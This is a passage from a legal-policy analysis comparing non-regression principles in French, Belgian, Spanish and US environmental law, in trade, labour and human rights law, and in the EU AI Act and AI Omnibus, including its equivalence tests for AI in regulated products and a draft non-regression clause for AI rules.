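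The judges also placed the burden of proof on the government. They annulled the order because the administration had failed to show either that the change was harmless or that other rules offered equivalent protection. Where evidence is scarce, as it is for AI, who bears this burden may decide most cases. Critics probably couldn't prove that postponing the AI duties would cause harm, and legislators probably couldn't prove that it wouldn't.

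### Belgium and Spain

In Belgium, standstill comes from the constitution, so it binds legislatures too. *Preserving Environmental Safeguards in the Anthropocene* (Pecchioli, 2024) explains that Article 23 guarantees a right to the protection of a healthy environment, and that the Constitutional Court acknowledged in 2006 that this implies a standstill obligation. The obligation is looser than the French one. The court asks whether a change substantially reduces protection and, if so, whether a public interest justifies the reduction. In the French case on artificial lakes, the judges did not consider whether farmers' need for water might outweigh the loss.

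Courts need some way to ignore trivial changes, but the word "substantially" encourages legislators to reduce protection in small steps. Suppose a court could measure protection numerically and overlooked any reduction of less than 10%. Five successive cuts of 5% would each pass, although together they would lower protection by about 23%. Pecchioli prefers to measure regression against the law in force immediately before the change, so each cut that survives lowers the next baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the law on the date the principle was enacted, would show the accumulated loss, but it would not cover protections adopted later, and legislators could repeal those freely.

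Pecchioli also discusses whether courts should judge a measure alone or as part of a package. She reports a preference for judging the package as a whole where its measures address the same problem or protect the same ecosystem. That would also rule out treating the AI Omnibus's new bans as compensation for its postponement.

Spain's Supreme Court has focused on the authority's reasons. In a series of planning cases around 2011 and 2012, local authorities had opened green space to development. The court required a specific and unusually thorough justification for giving up the protection, beyond the ordinary freedom to revise a plan. This test is easy to apply, because a judge only has to confirm that the green space shrank and then read the file. But a well-advised authority may learn to write better reasons without making better decisions. Recital 40 of the AI Omnibus would probably satisfy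 an ordinary duty to give reasons, but perhaps not one this strict, since it contains no estimate of the harm from the delay.

### Counting tonnes in the United States

These judgments are often unnecessary in American law because many of its pollution rules set numerical limits. A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which it must renew at least every five years. Since 1987, section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act has generally barred authorities from *backsliding*, which means renewing a permit with weaker limits than before. If the old permit allowed 2 milligrams of zinc per litre and the new one would allow 3, the new limit is clearly weaker.

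The Act lists exceptions. An authority may relax a limit if, for example, the factory has changed substantially, new information would have justified a weaker limit from the start, or the operator installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still could not comply. Even then, the new limit must meet the national standards in force for that industry, and the river must still meet its water quality standard.

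The Clean Air Act applies a similar idea to whole programmes. Each state has a plan for meeting national air quality standards, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve any revision. Under section 110(l), the EPA may not approve a revision that would interfere with meeting those standards. Section 193 is stricter, but it covers only control requirements from before November 1990 in areas that still violate a standard. A state may change such a requirement only if the change ensures equal or greater reductions of the same pollutant.

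To show equivalence, a state estimates how many tonnes the old measure removes and proposes a substitute that removes at least as many. The substitute reductions have to be permanent and enforceable, they must go beyond what other rules already require, and they should arrive at about the same time as the old ones end. Suppose a state wants to drop its rule on solvent vapour from printing works and limit the solvent in paint instead. With invented figures, and the three factors from the emissions formula that the National Emissions Collaborative uses, the calculation looks like this:

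| | Printing rule | Paint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without the rule, tonnes a year | 400 | 1,000 |
| Control efficiency | 90% | 40% |
| Rule effectiveness | 80% | 80% |
| Rule penetration | 75% | 75% |
| Reduction, tonnes a year | 216 | 240 |

The paint rule removes 24 tonnes more, so the exchange looks acceptable if all 240 tonnes are new reductions. If a federal rule already obliges paint manufacturers to cut 50 of those tonnes, only 190 are new, and the state has to find another 26. The French judges applied the same reasoning when they refused to count safeguards that already existed.

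Timing also matters. If all 240 tonnes count but the paint rule starts a year after the printing rule ends, an extra 216 tonnes enter the air that year. The paint rule cuts only 24 tonnes a year more than the printing rule did, so the state needs nine years to make up the difference. A regulator who reviewed the AI Omnibus this way would look for another measure that reduces the same harms between August 2026 and December 2027, because the postponement itself does not reduce them.

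A numerical test can also let regulators drop a rule that has outlived its purpose, the kind of rule that worried the French senators. Many American states used to require special nozzles at petrol stations to catch vapour escaping during refuelling. Carmakers later had to build vapour-catching canisters into cars, and in 2012 the EPA began to let states drop the nozzles. States could calculate how many tonnes of emissions the nozzles still prevented as older cars left the road. Some nozzles interfered with the canisters, so removing them would eventually reduce emissions. Someone who compared only the texts would have recorded the change as the loss of a safeguard.

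The tonnage figures are uncertain because both rule effectiveness and rule penetration are usually estimates. Equal tonnages may also do different amounts of harm, since solvents can differ in toxicity and a tonne released beside a school does more harm than one released in a desert. Section 110(l) also lets a state justify higher emissions by using air quality modelling to show that the air will still meet the standards. A state may therefore be able to let pollution rise in a region with clean air.

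### Whether the principle prevents rollback

*National Report on Recent Developments in Environmental Law* (Jolivet and Hervé-Fournereau, 2026) describes an accelerating decline in French environmental protection since at least 2022, which intensified to an unprecedented degree in 2025 and early 2026. A law of March 2025 softened the penalties for individuals who harm protected species without intent or gross negligence. Another, in April, exempted projects from applying for special permission if the risk to such species is not "sufficiently established". A third, in August, made it easier to obtain that permission for farm reservoirs. In February 2026 two ministers changed the rules so that farmers who shoot wolves to defend their herds must report the shooting but no longer need a permit.

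Three of these four changes are statutes, which the principle cannot stop because it is only a provision in an ordinary law. When two laws of equal rank conflict, the later or more specific one normally prevails, so Parliament can make an exception to the principle without repealing it. Ministers issued the fourth change, the wolf rules, so a court can test them against the principle. The government might then rely on evidence that the wolf population has recovered, which is the kind of exception Prieur accepts.

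The artificial lakes show how quickly Parliament can act. The Conseil d'État noted in its English summary of the ruling that another law could override the non-regression principle. In May 2026 the National Assembly adopted an amendment to a farm bill that would exempt the rules on new lakes that take up less than a hectare of wetland from the principle. In *Amendement n° 2274*, Fesneau, Balanant and colleagues (2026) presented this exemption as the natural consequence of the judgment, since Parliament could do by law what ministers could not do by order.

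Parliament passed the farm bill on 21 July, less than five months after the ruling. SNPN's *BGZH n°39* (2026), the wetlands bulletin of a French nature protection society, reports that the final text makes artificial reservoirs easier to create and so bypasses the court's decision. The law also makes the conditions for a project in a wetland depend on the functions that wetland performs. Tour du Valat (2026), a wetland research institute, had objected in June that this would turn degradation into a ground for exemption. The more degraded a wetland already is, the less a developer has to do to compensate for destroying it. Negotiators from the two houses did remove a Senate clause that would have narrowed the legal definition of a wetland, according to SNPN.

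A constitutional rule can stop Parliament from weakening environmental protection, at least for a time. The same 2016 law that created the non-regression principle also banned neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, from September 2018. In 2025 Parliament voted to allow some of them again in exceptional cases. Jolivet and Hervé-Fournereau report that the Constitutional Council struck this down in August 2025 because it deprived the constitutional right to a balanced and healthy environment of legal safeguards. The 2026 farm bill was another attempt, allowing two banned neonicotinoids for certain crops (David, 2026, *Le Sénat approuve le projet de loi d'urgence agricole*). In August the Council struck out several of its clauses, including looser rules on hedges, according to a statement from the farmers' union Jeunes Agriculteurs (2026), but most of the law survived.

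*Amendement n° CD17* (Lambert, 2021) would have written non-regression into the constitution. Lambert argued that Parliament could still change the law but would have to evaluate and justify its choices more carefully. The National Assembly's committee rejected the amendment.

This evidence does not prove that the principle is useless, because protection might have fallen further without it. Jolivet and Hervé-Fournereau give an expert overview but do not count stronger and weaker rules, and nobody knows how many orders ministers never issued because they expected to lose in court. In the case of the lakes, the principle also moved the decision from a ministerial order to a public vote in Parliament. But a government with a majority can win that vote, and the resulting law is then harder to challenge than the order was.

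### What carries over to AI rules

The environmental comparisons work best where certain conditions hold, and AI rules meet only some of them.

| Condition | In environmental law | In the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A common unit | Tonnes of the same pollutant | None for discrimination, injury or loss of privacy |
| A fixed threshold | One hectare, or 2 milligrams per litre | Dates, fines and the list of high-risk uses, but no general figure for accuracy or bias |
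| An old rule already in force | The 2021 order on lakes | The AI literacy duty, but not the high-risk duties |
| A list of what the rule covers | The French inventory of bodies of water | A register of high-risk systems, which will fill up only as the duties begin |
| An author whom the rule binds | Ministers and American states | The Commission when it uses delegated powers, but not Parliament and the Council |

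The most serious gap is the lack of a unit for measuring protection. Harmonised standards may set numerical limits for particular products, such as a maximum error rate for a medical device, and a later revision could then be as easy to check as a change to a discharge permit. A single unit for all the harms the AI Act covers is unlikely.

The French method is more promising in the meantime because it doesn't need a unit of measurement. The test is whether every system that could do notable harm still has to pass some check. The Commission's original plan to end registration for supposedly harmless systems would probably have failed. The final law's shorter registration entry would have a better chance of passing, much like the case-by-case check for racetracks.

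The postponement would do worse, because it leaves high-risk systems without the Act's checks in the meantime. But in all three French cases, the old rules were already in force, so the rulings don't settle whether delaying a duty that has never applied counts as a regression. No court is likely to settle that for the AI Omnibus either. The EU treaties contain no explicit non-regression principle, so these tests can help an evaluator judge the law but don't bind the legislators who wrote it.

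## Non-regression clauses in trade, labour and human rights law

The EU has, however, accepted a limited non-regression rule in the Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA), which has governed its trade with the United Kingdom since 2021. During the Brexit negotiations, the EU worried that the UK would lower its labour and environmental standards and that British companies would then undercut European ones. The TCA therefore restricts how far either side may lower its standards.

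### The EU–UK agreement

Article 387 of the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement covers labour and social standards, and Article 391 covers the environment and the climate. Neither side may "weaken or reduce, in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties", its protection below the level of 31 December 2020, when the Brexit transition period ended. Both articles count a failure to enforce the law effectively as a way of weakening protection, so a government can break this rule without changing any law.

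The EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA) defines a labour level of protection in a way that partly settles how to treat offsets. The definition, reproduced in Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on labour and social policy*, covers the protection that the law provides "overall" in each of five areas, such as workplace safety and workers' rights to information. On a natural reading, a government may make up for a weaker safety rule with a stronger safety rule, but not with better information rights. For the EU, only standards common to all member states count, so France could drop a national rule that goes beyond EU law without putting the EU in breach. The climate clause is easier to check because it contains a number. According to Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on environment and climate change*, the EU's baseline for greenhouse gases is its 40%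 reduction target for 2030.

If one side suspects a breach, it must first consult the other and can then ask for a panel of experts. The losing side may choose how to comply. If it doesn't comply, the other side may suspend some of its own obligations, for example by charging tariffs, but only up to the value of the trade benefits it has lost. A breach that injures many workers but costs foreign competitors little will therefore bring only a small penalty. Workers cannot rely on the agreement in court.

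Article 411 adds a remedy that applies even if neither side has lowered a standard. If significant differences between the two sides' standards have material effects on trade or investment, either side may take *rebalancing measures*, which would probably be tariffs. The EU could do this if it raised its standards and Britain's stayed the same. It would need reliable evidence of the effects and could do no more than was strictly necessary. If the other side objects, an arbitration tribunal has 30 days to rule.

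Neither side has used these procedures so far. The EU raised concerns about a 2023 British law that let employers name workers who had to keep working during a strike, but the UK has since repealed it. To win a case, the EU would have had to show that restricting strikes by, say, ambulance crews affected trade or investment with the EU.

The agreement does not help with the AI Omnibus. It covers some harms that AI can cause at work, such as discrimination, but its baseline is the level of protection on 31 December 2020, before the AI Act existed. Postponing the Act's duties therefore cannot take protection below that baseline.

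### How the United States lost to Guatemala

In 2017, an arbitration panel interpreted a similar trade condition in a case the United States had brought against Guatemala under CAFTA-DR, a free trade agreement that also includes the Dominican Republic and four other Central American countries. Article 16.2.1(a) of the agreement requires each country to enforce its own labour laws. A country breaches the article only if it fails to enforce them "through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and the failure affects trade between the parties.

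The United States and Guatemala disagreed about what "affecting trade" means, according to the CAFTA-DR arbitral panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017). Guatemala argued that the United States had to prove a change in prices or trade flows. The panel rejected this because a company may keep its savings as profit, and because a foreign government can rarely see the company's books. The United States argued that a fall in an exporter's labour costs was enough. The panel rejected that too, and asked instead whether the failure to enforce labour law gave an employer engaged in trade some competitive advantage. It did not require proof that Guatemala had acted deliberately.

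The main claim concerned labour courts that had ordered employers to reinstate or compensate workers they had illegally dismissed for union activity, but then failed to enforce the orders. The United States proved such failures at eight workplaces, affecting 74 workers, but proved an effect on trade at only one.

| Employer | What the United States proved | What it did not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Four port companies | Courts did not enforce their orders | That exporters paid less as a result, or enough less to gain an advantage |
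| Fribo, clothing | 15 workers returned after three months, seven of them without their back pay | That this stopped other workers from organising |
| Alianza, clothing | One worker did not get his or her job back | The same failure for 32 others, or any effect on the rest of the workforce |
| Solesa, rubber | Two workers did not get their jobs back | That Solesa exported to the treaty countries, or that other producers copied it |
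| Avandia, clothing | Avandia dismissed all nine leaders of a new union, and seven were still out nine months later | Nothing further needed: the panel inferred an advantage |

The panel doubted whether eight failures in about five years formed a "course" of inaction, but rejected the claim even assuming they did. The United States had not shown that the eight cases together affected trade, though they might have been recurring. The Avandia case did affect trade, but a single case is not recurring, and there was too little evidence about the court's conduct to call it sustained.

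The second claim was that labour inspectors had done their job badly. Most of the incidents happened after August 2011, when the United States requested the panel, so they could not establish a breach. The United States proved one of the five earlier allegations: Fribo's managers had obstructed inspectors in September 2007 and the labour ministry had done nothing about it. The panel treated this as an isolated failure.

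The United States had to prove every element, often with information that only Guatemalan companies or officials had, and the panel could not force employers to disclose their accounts. But the panel was more practical about the Fribo inspections. The inspectors' own reports showed that the ministry should have acted. Guatemala could easily have produced evidence of any action but produced none, so the panel concluded that the ministry had done nothing. French judges go further and require the government to show that relaxing an environmental rule is harmless. Even the panel's approach would help with AI. An applicants' group could show that it had sent a market surveillance authority twenty complaints about a ranking program, and the authority would then have to show what it did with them.

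Three labour law experts argue that the panel "got it wrong", according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Labor Experts Censure "Wrong Turn" in CAFTA Arbitration Decision* (2018). The panel read the trade condition more strictly than the United States did, but most of the damage to the American case came from the treaty's wording and gaps in the evidence. The United States cited United Nations and International Labour Organization reports of widespread violations only to rebut Guatemala, not to support a claim about the whole system. The ruling also came nine years after the unions' first complaint, according to the Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*.

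The TCA omits the words "sustained or recurring". A legal study commissioned by the TUC, the British trade union federation, concludes that a single breach could therefore be enough if it affects trade or investment (*Protecting workers' rights using the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement*). Under that wording, the Avandia case might have succeeded on its own, although the complainant would also have had to show that protection had fallen below the baseline.

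### The "general level of protection" in EU labour law

EU labour directives set minimum standards, so a member state with higher standards might lower them to the minimum and blame the EU. Several directives contain a clause against this. Under clause 8(3) of the 1999 framework agreement on fixed-term work, which a directive made binding, implementing the agreement "shall not constitute valid grounds for reducing the general level of protection" of workers in its field.

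The leading interpretation of a non-regression clause is the European Court of Justice's *Angelidaki & Ors* (2009), joined cases C-378/07 to C-380/07. Fourteen people had worked for local authorities in Crete on fixed-term contracts that their employers did not renew. According to the Greek court that heard their cases, a 1920 law turned a fixed-term contract, even a worker's first, into a permanent one if the job met a permanent need. A 2004 decree largely ended this for public employees. It protected only people with successive contracts, but also capped the number and total length of those contracts and added compensation and penalties.

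The Court of Justice held that clause 8(3) doesn't prohibit every reduction. It applies only if two conditions are met:

1. The reduction is connected with implementing the agreement. Later amendments can count as implementation, but a reduction that serves a separate aim is allowed.
2. The reduction affects the general level of protection. It must be large enough to have an overall effect on national law about fixed-term contracts.

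The first condition gives governments an easy defence. Greece argued that it wanted to protect competitive recruitment to the civil service, and it could point to a 1994 law that had already banned the conversion of some contracts. The Court left Greek judges to decide whether that was the real reason. If a similar clause applied to the AI Omnibus, legislators could say they were pursuing competitiveness.

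Under the second condition, judges compare the whole of national law on fixed-term work before and after the change. A loss that affects only a limited category of workers doesn't count, and new safeguards can offset a loss. The European Court of Justice gave no percentage for "limited". If 4% of fixed-term workers lost all their protection and the other 96% lost none, the clause would probably allow it, as long as the law still met the agreement's minimum requirements. The Court took the same approach in *Francesca Sorge v Poste Italiane SpA* (2010), about an Italian law that no longer required a replacement worker's contract to name the absent employee.

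On this reading, the lower fines for small mid-caps would probably pass, because they concern a limited group of companies. Postponing the high-risk duties would be harder to defend, because it affects almost everyone those duties protect. The new bans would be a weak offset because they don't target the same harms as the weakened rules, whereas the Greek safeguards targeted the same abuse as the penalty they replaced.

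The Court of Justice found the clause too imprecise for workers to rely on directly in court. National judges must interpret their own law in line with the clause as far as possible, but they cannot set aside a national law that conflicts with it.

### "No diminution of rights" in Northern Ireland

In Article 2(1) of the Windsor Framework, the part of the Brexit withdrawal agreement that deals with Northern Ireland, the UK promises that Brexit will cause "no diminution of rights, safeguards or equality of opportunity", as set out in a chapter of the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 peace agreement. According to the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's *Factsheet*, the baseline is the rights that EU law protected in Northern Ireland on 31 December 2020. Judges there must disapply an Act of Parliament if it conflicts with a directly enforceable part of this promise.

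The Northern Ireland courts developed a test with six steps in a case about abortion rules. A claimant has to show that:

1. the case involves a right or safeguard from the relevant chapter of the 1998 agreement;
2. the law of Northern Ireland gave effect to that right by 31 December 2020;
3. EU law underpinned that domestic law;
4. Brexit removed some or all of that support;
5. people now enjoy the right less than before;
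6. this would not have happened if the UK had stayed in the EU.

The fifth step compares protection before and after the change. The sixth compares the present with a hypothetical alternative, much like asking what the AI Act's original timetable would have achieved. The comparison is easier in Northern Ireland because a judge can often make it by checking whether EU law would have forbidden the new rule, without estimating how many companies would have complied.

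*Dillon* is the test's hardest case so far. In 2023 Parliament passed the Legacy Act, which offered conditional immunity from prosecution for crimes committed during the conflict. The EU's Victims' Directive gives victims the right to challenge a decision not to prosecute, and immunity would have made that right useless. The High Court in Belfast therefore disapplied the immunity provisions, and the Court of Appeal unanimously agreed.

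The UK Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision on 7 May 2026. It held that a claimant can rely on Article 2(1) only if it creates a clear and precise obligation when read with the relevant part of the 1998 agreement, and that the paragraphs behind the victims' claim were too general. The judges added that the Victims' Directive did not regulate a national policy of immunity in any case. Scottish Legal News' *Stormont divided after UK Supreme Court backs government on Legacy Act challenge* reports that the victims' lawyer said they might take the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

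In the *Supreme Court Dillon Judgment Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the government welcomes the ruling as confirming that Article 2 protects rights "concerned with ending the sectarian conflict". Murray (2026), in *Hollowing out Northern Ireland's Post-Brexit Rights Protections in Re Dillon*, objects that the judges should have tested the precision of the EU directive, which is a legal text, rather than that of the 1998 agreement, which only identifies the kinds of rights involved. He also points out that a 2020 government explainer named the Victims' Directive among the protected laws. The explainer stayed online for almost six years and disappeared the day after the ruling.

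The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden is more optimistic. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Dillon ruling legal bulwark against rights diminution*, he calls Article 2(1) a permanent legal framework against the diminution of "some rights" and notes that the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that courts could not enforce it. Both views can be correct, because the strength of the protection depends on which right is at stake. The six anti-discrimination directives listed in an annex to the Framework can still support a claim, but the prospects are now poor for the other rights that the general wording was supposed to cover.

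### The four clauses compared

| | EU–UK agreement | CAFTA-DR | Fixed-term work directive | Windsor Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected subject | Labour, social, environmental and climate standards | Enforcement of existing labour law | Workers on fixed-term contracts | Rights in a chapter of the 1998 agreement that EU law supported |
| Baseline | 31 December 2020 | The country's own law at the time | National law before the implementing measure | 31 December 2020, as if the UK had stayed in the EU |
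| Threshold | Any weakening that affects trade or investment | A sustained or recurring failure that affects trade | A reduction of the general level, connected with implementation | Any diminution caused by Brexit, if the obligation is clear and precise |
| Proof | Untested; the complaining government would probably have to show the effect on trade | The complaining government proves every element | National judges compare the laws as a whole | The claimant passes all six steps and shows a precise obligation |
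| Remedy | Consultation, expert panel, then suspended trade benefits | Consultation, arbitration, then a fine | Interpretation of national law in line with the clause | Judges disapply the conflicting law |

Each clause forbids a reduction only if a further condition is met, such as an effect on trade or a link with Brexit. The drafters included these conditions because a trade agreement exists to regulate trade, and the UK had promised only that Brexit itself would not reduce rights. But a program that wrongly rejects an applicant harms her just as much whether or not the rejection affects trade, so a clause meant to protect people from AI should omit such conditions.

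### What AI law contains now

The AI Act has no non-regression clause that binds Parliament and the Council, but it does limit the changes the Commission may make to parts of the Act through delegated acts. Article 7(3), for instance, lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list only if this does not decrease the overall level of protection. Article 6(8) sets a similar condition for changes to the exemption for supposedly harmless systems. Neither provision explains how to measure that level. The AI Omnibus has added another such test for product-safety law.

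Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets the EU and its member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. The agreement on fixed-term work contains a similar permission alongside a non-regression clause. The AI Act has no such clause for these rules, so it does not stop a government from abandoning them.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 21 preserves the human rights that people have under other laws, and Article 22 allows countries to give more protection than the convention requires. These provisions prevent a government from using the convention to justify restricting existing rights, but not from weakening its own AI rules for other reasons, as long as it still meets the convention's requirements.

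### Drafting a clause for AI rules

A clause that avoids most of these problems might read:

> A measure may not give any group of people materially less protection than the provisions listed in the annex would have given them on their original timetable. Failure to enforce those provisions counts as a measure. Before adopting a measure, the responsible institution must publish evidence that the measure meets this condition. A new safeguard counts only if it protects the same people from the same kind of harm and starts before the old protection ends. An institution may remove a duty if it shows that the duty is ineffective.

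The annex responds to *Dillon*, where the listed directives survived but the general promise did not. The words "any group" close the gap the Court of Justice left for limited categories. The reference to the original timetable means that duties count from the date the legislature first promised them, even if they have never applied.

"Materially" is the weakest word in the draft because it leaves judges to decide how much loss is too much. Without it, though, one badly drafted form could block a good reform. The annex could reduce the uncertainty by setting a threshold for each provision, which might be the share of hiring decisions a bias test covers or the time people wait for an answer to a complaint. Judges would measure every change against the original provisions, so that a large cut could not pass as a series of small ones.

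The clause also needs someone to enforce it. In Northern Ireland, the human rights and equality commissions may go to court even over a potential future breach. National equality bodies could have the same power for AI, because a job applicant usually can't tell that a ranking program has harmed her, let alone that a change in the law was responsible. The court should be able to suspend a measure before it takes effect, since a ruling nine years later would come too late for software that its provider replaces every year.

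If this clause had bound the legislators in 2026, they could probably still have postponed the duties that depend on standards, such as the duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but not the duty to tell applicants that a program is ranking them.

A non-regression clause in an ordinary regulation could not bind the European Parliament and the Council, just as the French principle cannot bind France's parliament. A treaty change could bind them but would need the agreement of every member state. An international agreement is more realistic. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and rank above its regulations, so a protocol to the Council of Europe's convention could contain a non-regression clause. The clause would have to be precise enough for courts to apply.

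The best argument for the clause is that it puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants the change, which can also demand data from companies and authorities. The clause would have required the Commission to try to estimate how many people the delay would harm. Companies that prepared for the original deadline would also benefit, because they could be more confident that competitors who waited would not gain an advantage.

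Opponents can reply that the clause would protect untested rules, and that the exception for ineffective duties helps only after someone has collected the evidence. Legislators might also respond by writing weaker rules initially. A parliament may be willing to try a strict rule if it can relax it later, but it will be more cautious if it expects that it can't. The clause could then reduce people's protection even though no later measure violated it.

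That last objection is serious for Parliament and the Council, for whom a duty to publish the evidence may be better than a ban on lowering protection. It is much weaker for the Commission, which only adjusts rules that others have written and must already maintain the overall level of protection when it does so. If that requirement also set a baseline, assigned the burden of proof and listed what counts as an offset, the legislators would lose no freedom.

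## Tests of equivalent protection in the AI Act and in other safety rules

The AI Omnibus contains two *equivalence tests*, procedures for deciding whether a different rule or design protects at least as well as the one it replaces. Both concern AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and machines. The Commission must now apply them through delegated acts, binding measures that Parliament and the Council can block. The Omnibus does not set out a method for either test, but regulators of aircraft, trains, food and personal data have long made similar decisions.

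### The two conditions in Article 2(13)

A company that builds AI into a lift has to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's law on lifts. If both laws demand the same thing, the company may have to prove it twice. In March 2026 Parliament wanted to take all the product laws in Section A of Annex I out of the AI Act's direct scope, on the assumption that they already regulated AI well enough. The Council and the Commission did not share that assumption, according to TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), a background paper from a joint venture of German testing companies. The final law took out only machinery. For products under the other eleven laws it added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties on two conditions:

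1. For health, safety or fundamental rights, the product law provides "an equivalent or higher level of protection" compared with the AI Act duty concerned.
2. The limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection that the AI Act provides.

Since both conditions must hold, a gain elsewhere cannot justify limiting a duty that fails the first one. The second condition can only block a limitation, and it matters when several limitations each look harmless. Suppose the Commission drops the duty to keep logs because the provider must still correct faults, then drops the duty to correct faults because the logs will reveal them. Either decision might be defensible alone, but together they would leave nobody looking for faults.

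The Commission may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and corrective action, along with the duties of importers and distributors. It may not limit the duties of deployers, the reporting of serious incidents or the conformity assessment. The power also does not cover systems that are high-risk only because of their use, so all the duties still apply to a program that ranks job applicants.

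The Commission must adopt its delegated acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties for AI in products begin. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720) to object, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against the objection. The Council needs a qualified majority. Both can reject an act but not amend it. Either may also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but revocation does not affect acts already in force.

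### What the Commission would have to compare

Article 2(13) doesn't define "equivalent" or specify a unit, a kind of evidence or a baseline. It also doesn't require anyone to check afterwards whether the finding was right. In recital 45, EU legislators ask only for appropriate consultations, including with experts, a request the Commission could satisfy with a table of article numbers.

The word "or" in the first condition is also ambiguous. The more convincing reading is that if an AI Act duty protects both safety and fundamental rights, the product law has to match it on both, because the condition compares the product law with "the requirement or obligation concerned". The second condition supports this reading, because the AI Act's overall protection includes fundamental rights. On a more generous reading, a product law that matches the AI Act on safety would qualify even if it did nothing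 for fundamental rights.

The legislators seem unsure how much overlap exists. In recital 5 they write that product laws may "in certain cases" achieve the same protection or more. But in recital 37 they write that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complements the product laws "without duplicating them". If that were true of every duty, the Commission would have nothing to limit, even though Article 2(13) obliges it to adopt an act.

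TÜV AI.Lab examined the twelve product laws then in Section A for rules on AI, self-evolving systems or autonomous systems. It found partial rules in the machinery regulation and none in the other eleven. The toy regulation of 2025 expressly leaves such rules to the AI Act. TÜV AI.Lab concludes that removing these products from the AI Act would deregulate them in practice, and that replacement rules would take five to ten years.

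That is useful evidence against Parliament's original plan, but it doesn't settle whether protection is equivalent, because a law can protect people from a danger it never mentions. For example, a rule that a lift must not move with its doors open protects passengers whether the fault lies in a relay or a neural network. TÜV AI.Lab's owners also earn money by testing products, so they have an interest in keeping the AI Act's requirements in place. Where its search found no matching rule, the Commission will have to argue that general rules have the same effect.

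Some duties should pass the test easily. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), for instance, requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, or 15 for implants. The AI Act also requires ten. The two laws impose similar checks on importers and distributors. Limiting such duties would save companies some paperwork without reducing patients' protection. A delegated act confined to them would fulfil the Commission's obligation without much controversy.

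Duties that depend on standards, such as the duty to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, are much harder to compare. The European Parliament's researchers report that by October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development. The Commission may therefore have to compare a product law with a duty whose content is still unknown. It could leave such duties out for now and add them later, since its power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

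By the same deadline, 1 August 2027, the Commission must also publish guidelines on three existing provisions that let companies include AI Act work in the risk and quality management they already do. This is a less risky way to remove duplication than limiting duties, because a lift maker, for example, could keep one risk file instead of two and still have to meet every requirement of both laws. If the guidelines work, fewer duties will need limiting.

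### The second test: machinery

The legislators moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must ensure that the relevant parts of the AI Act "are reflected" and that the level of protection is "consistent" with the Act. Civil aviation rules have a still weaker link to the AI Act.

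| | Products still in Section A | Machinery | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must achieve | Equivalent or higher protection, and no overall reduction | AI Act requirements "reflected", protection "consistent" | AI Act requirements "taken into account" |
| Deadline | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | None |
| If the Commission does nothing | AI Act duties apply in full from August 2028 | Only the Machinery Regulation's present rules apply | Only aviation law applies |

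The last row matters most. If the Commission misses its deadline under Article 2(13), companies face double regulation and will complain, but if it misses the deadline for machinery, workers go without protection and may not notice. The wording differs too. Two laws can be consistent, in that they have the same aims, without being equally strict. In recital 42 the legislators say they want to avoid a legal gap, which supports a demanding interpretation, but "equivalent" would have been clearer.

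Trade unions object to the whole arrangement. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and only the driver's reaction prevents an accident. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the software failed. Ståhl and Romani, who represent the European Trade Union Confederation, fear that the Commission will transfer a diluted version of the AI Act's safeguards. They want the Commission to finish the transfer well before August 2028, publish a timetable and show how it carries over each safeguard.

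The defenders point out that until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards will be presumed to meet the new machinery requirements. Ståhl and Romani also reject this reassurance, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace one. They are right about the law. If the Commission forgot to transfer the duty to keep logs, a manufacturer could ignore the standard on logs without breaking any rule.

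Their description of a two-year limbo needs qualifying. AI in machines would not have had to meet the high-risk duties before August 2028 in any case. If the Commission delivers on time, machinery will have lost the same twelve months as lifts and toys. The Machinery Regulation also contains rules for machines whose behaviour evolves by itself, as TÜV AI.Lab explains. Such machines must stay within defined limits, record safety-related decisions and allow people to correct them. But these rules don't cover AI that stops learning before the sale, which is the kind most manufacturers use. Some of those systems might also have escaped the AI Act's high-risk duties, because they don't require an outside check.

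A larger gap may open in employers' duties. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers who use a high-risk system at work to inform the workers affected and to put competent people in charge of oversight, but it is not among the provisions that the Commission must reflect in machinery law. The omission makes sense for a regulation addressed to manufacturers, and general workplace safety law still obliges employers to inform and train staff. Even so, the forklift driver loses a specific right to know that AI controls the brakes, which even perfect rules for manufacturers might not restore.

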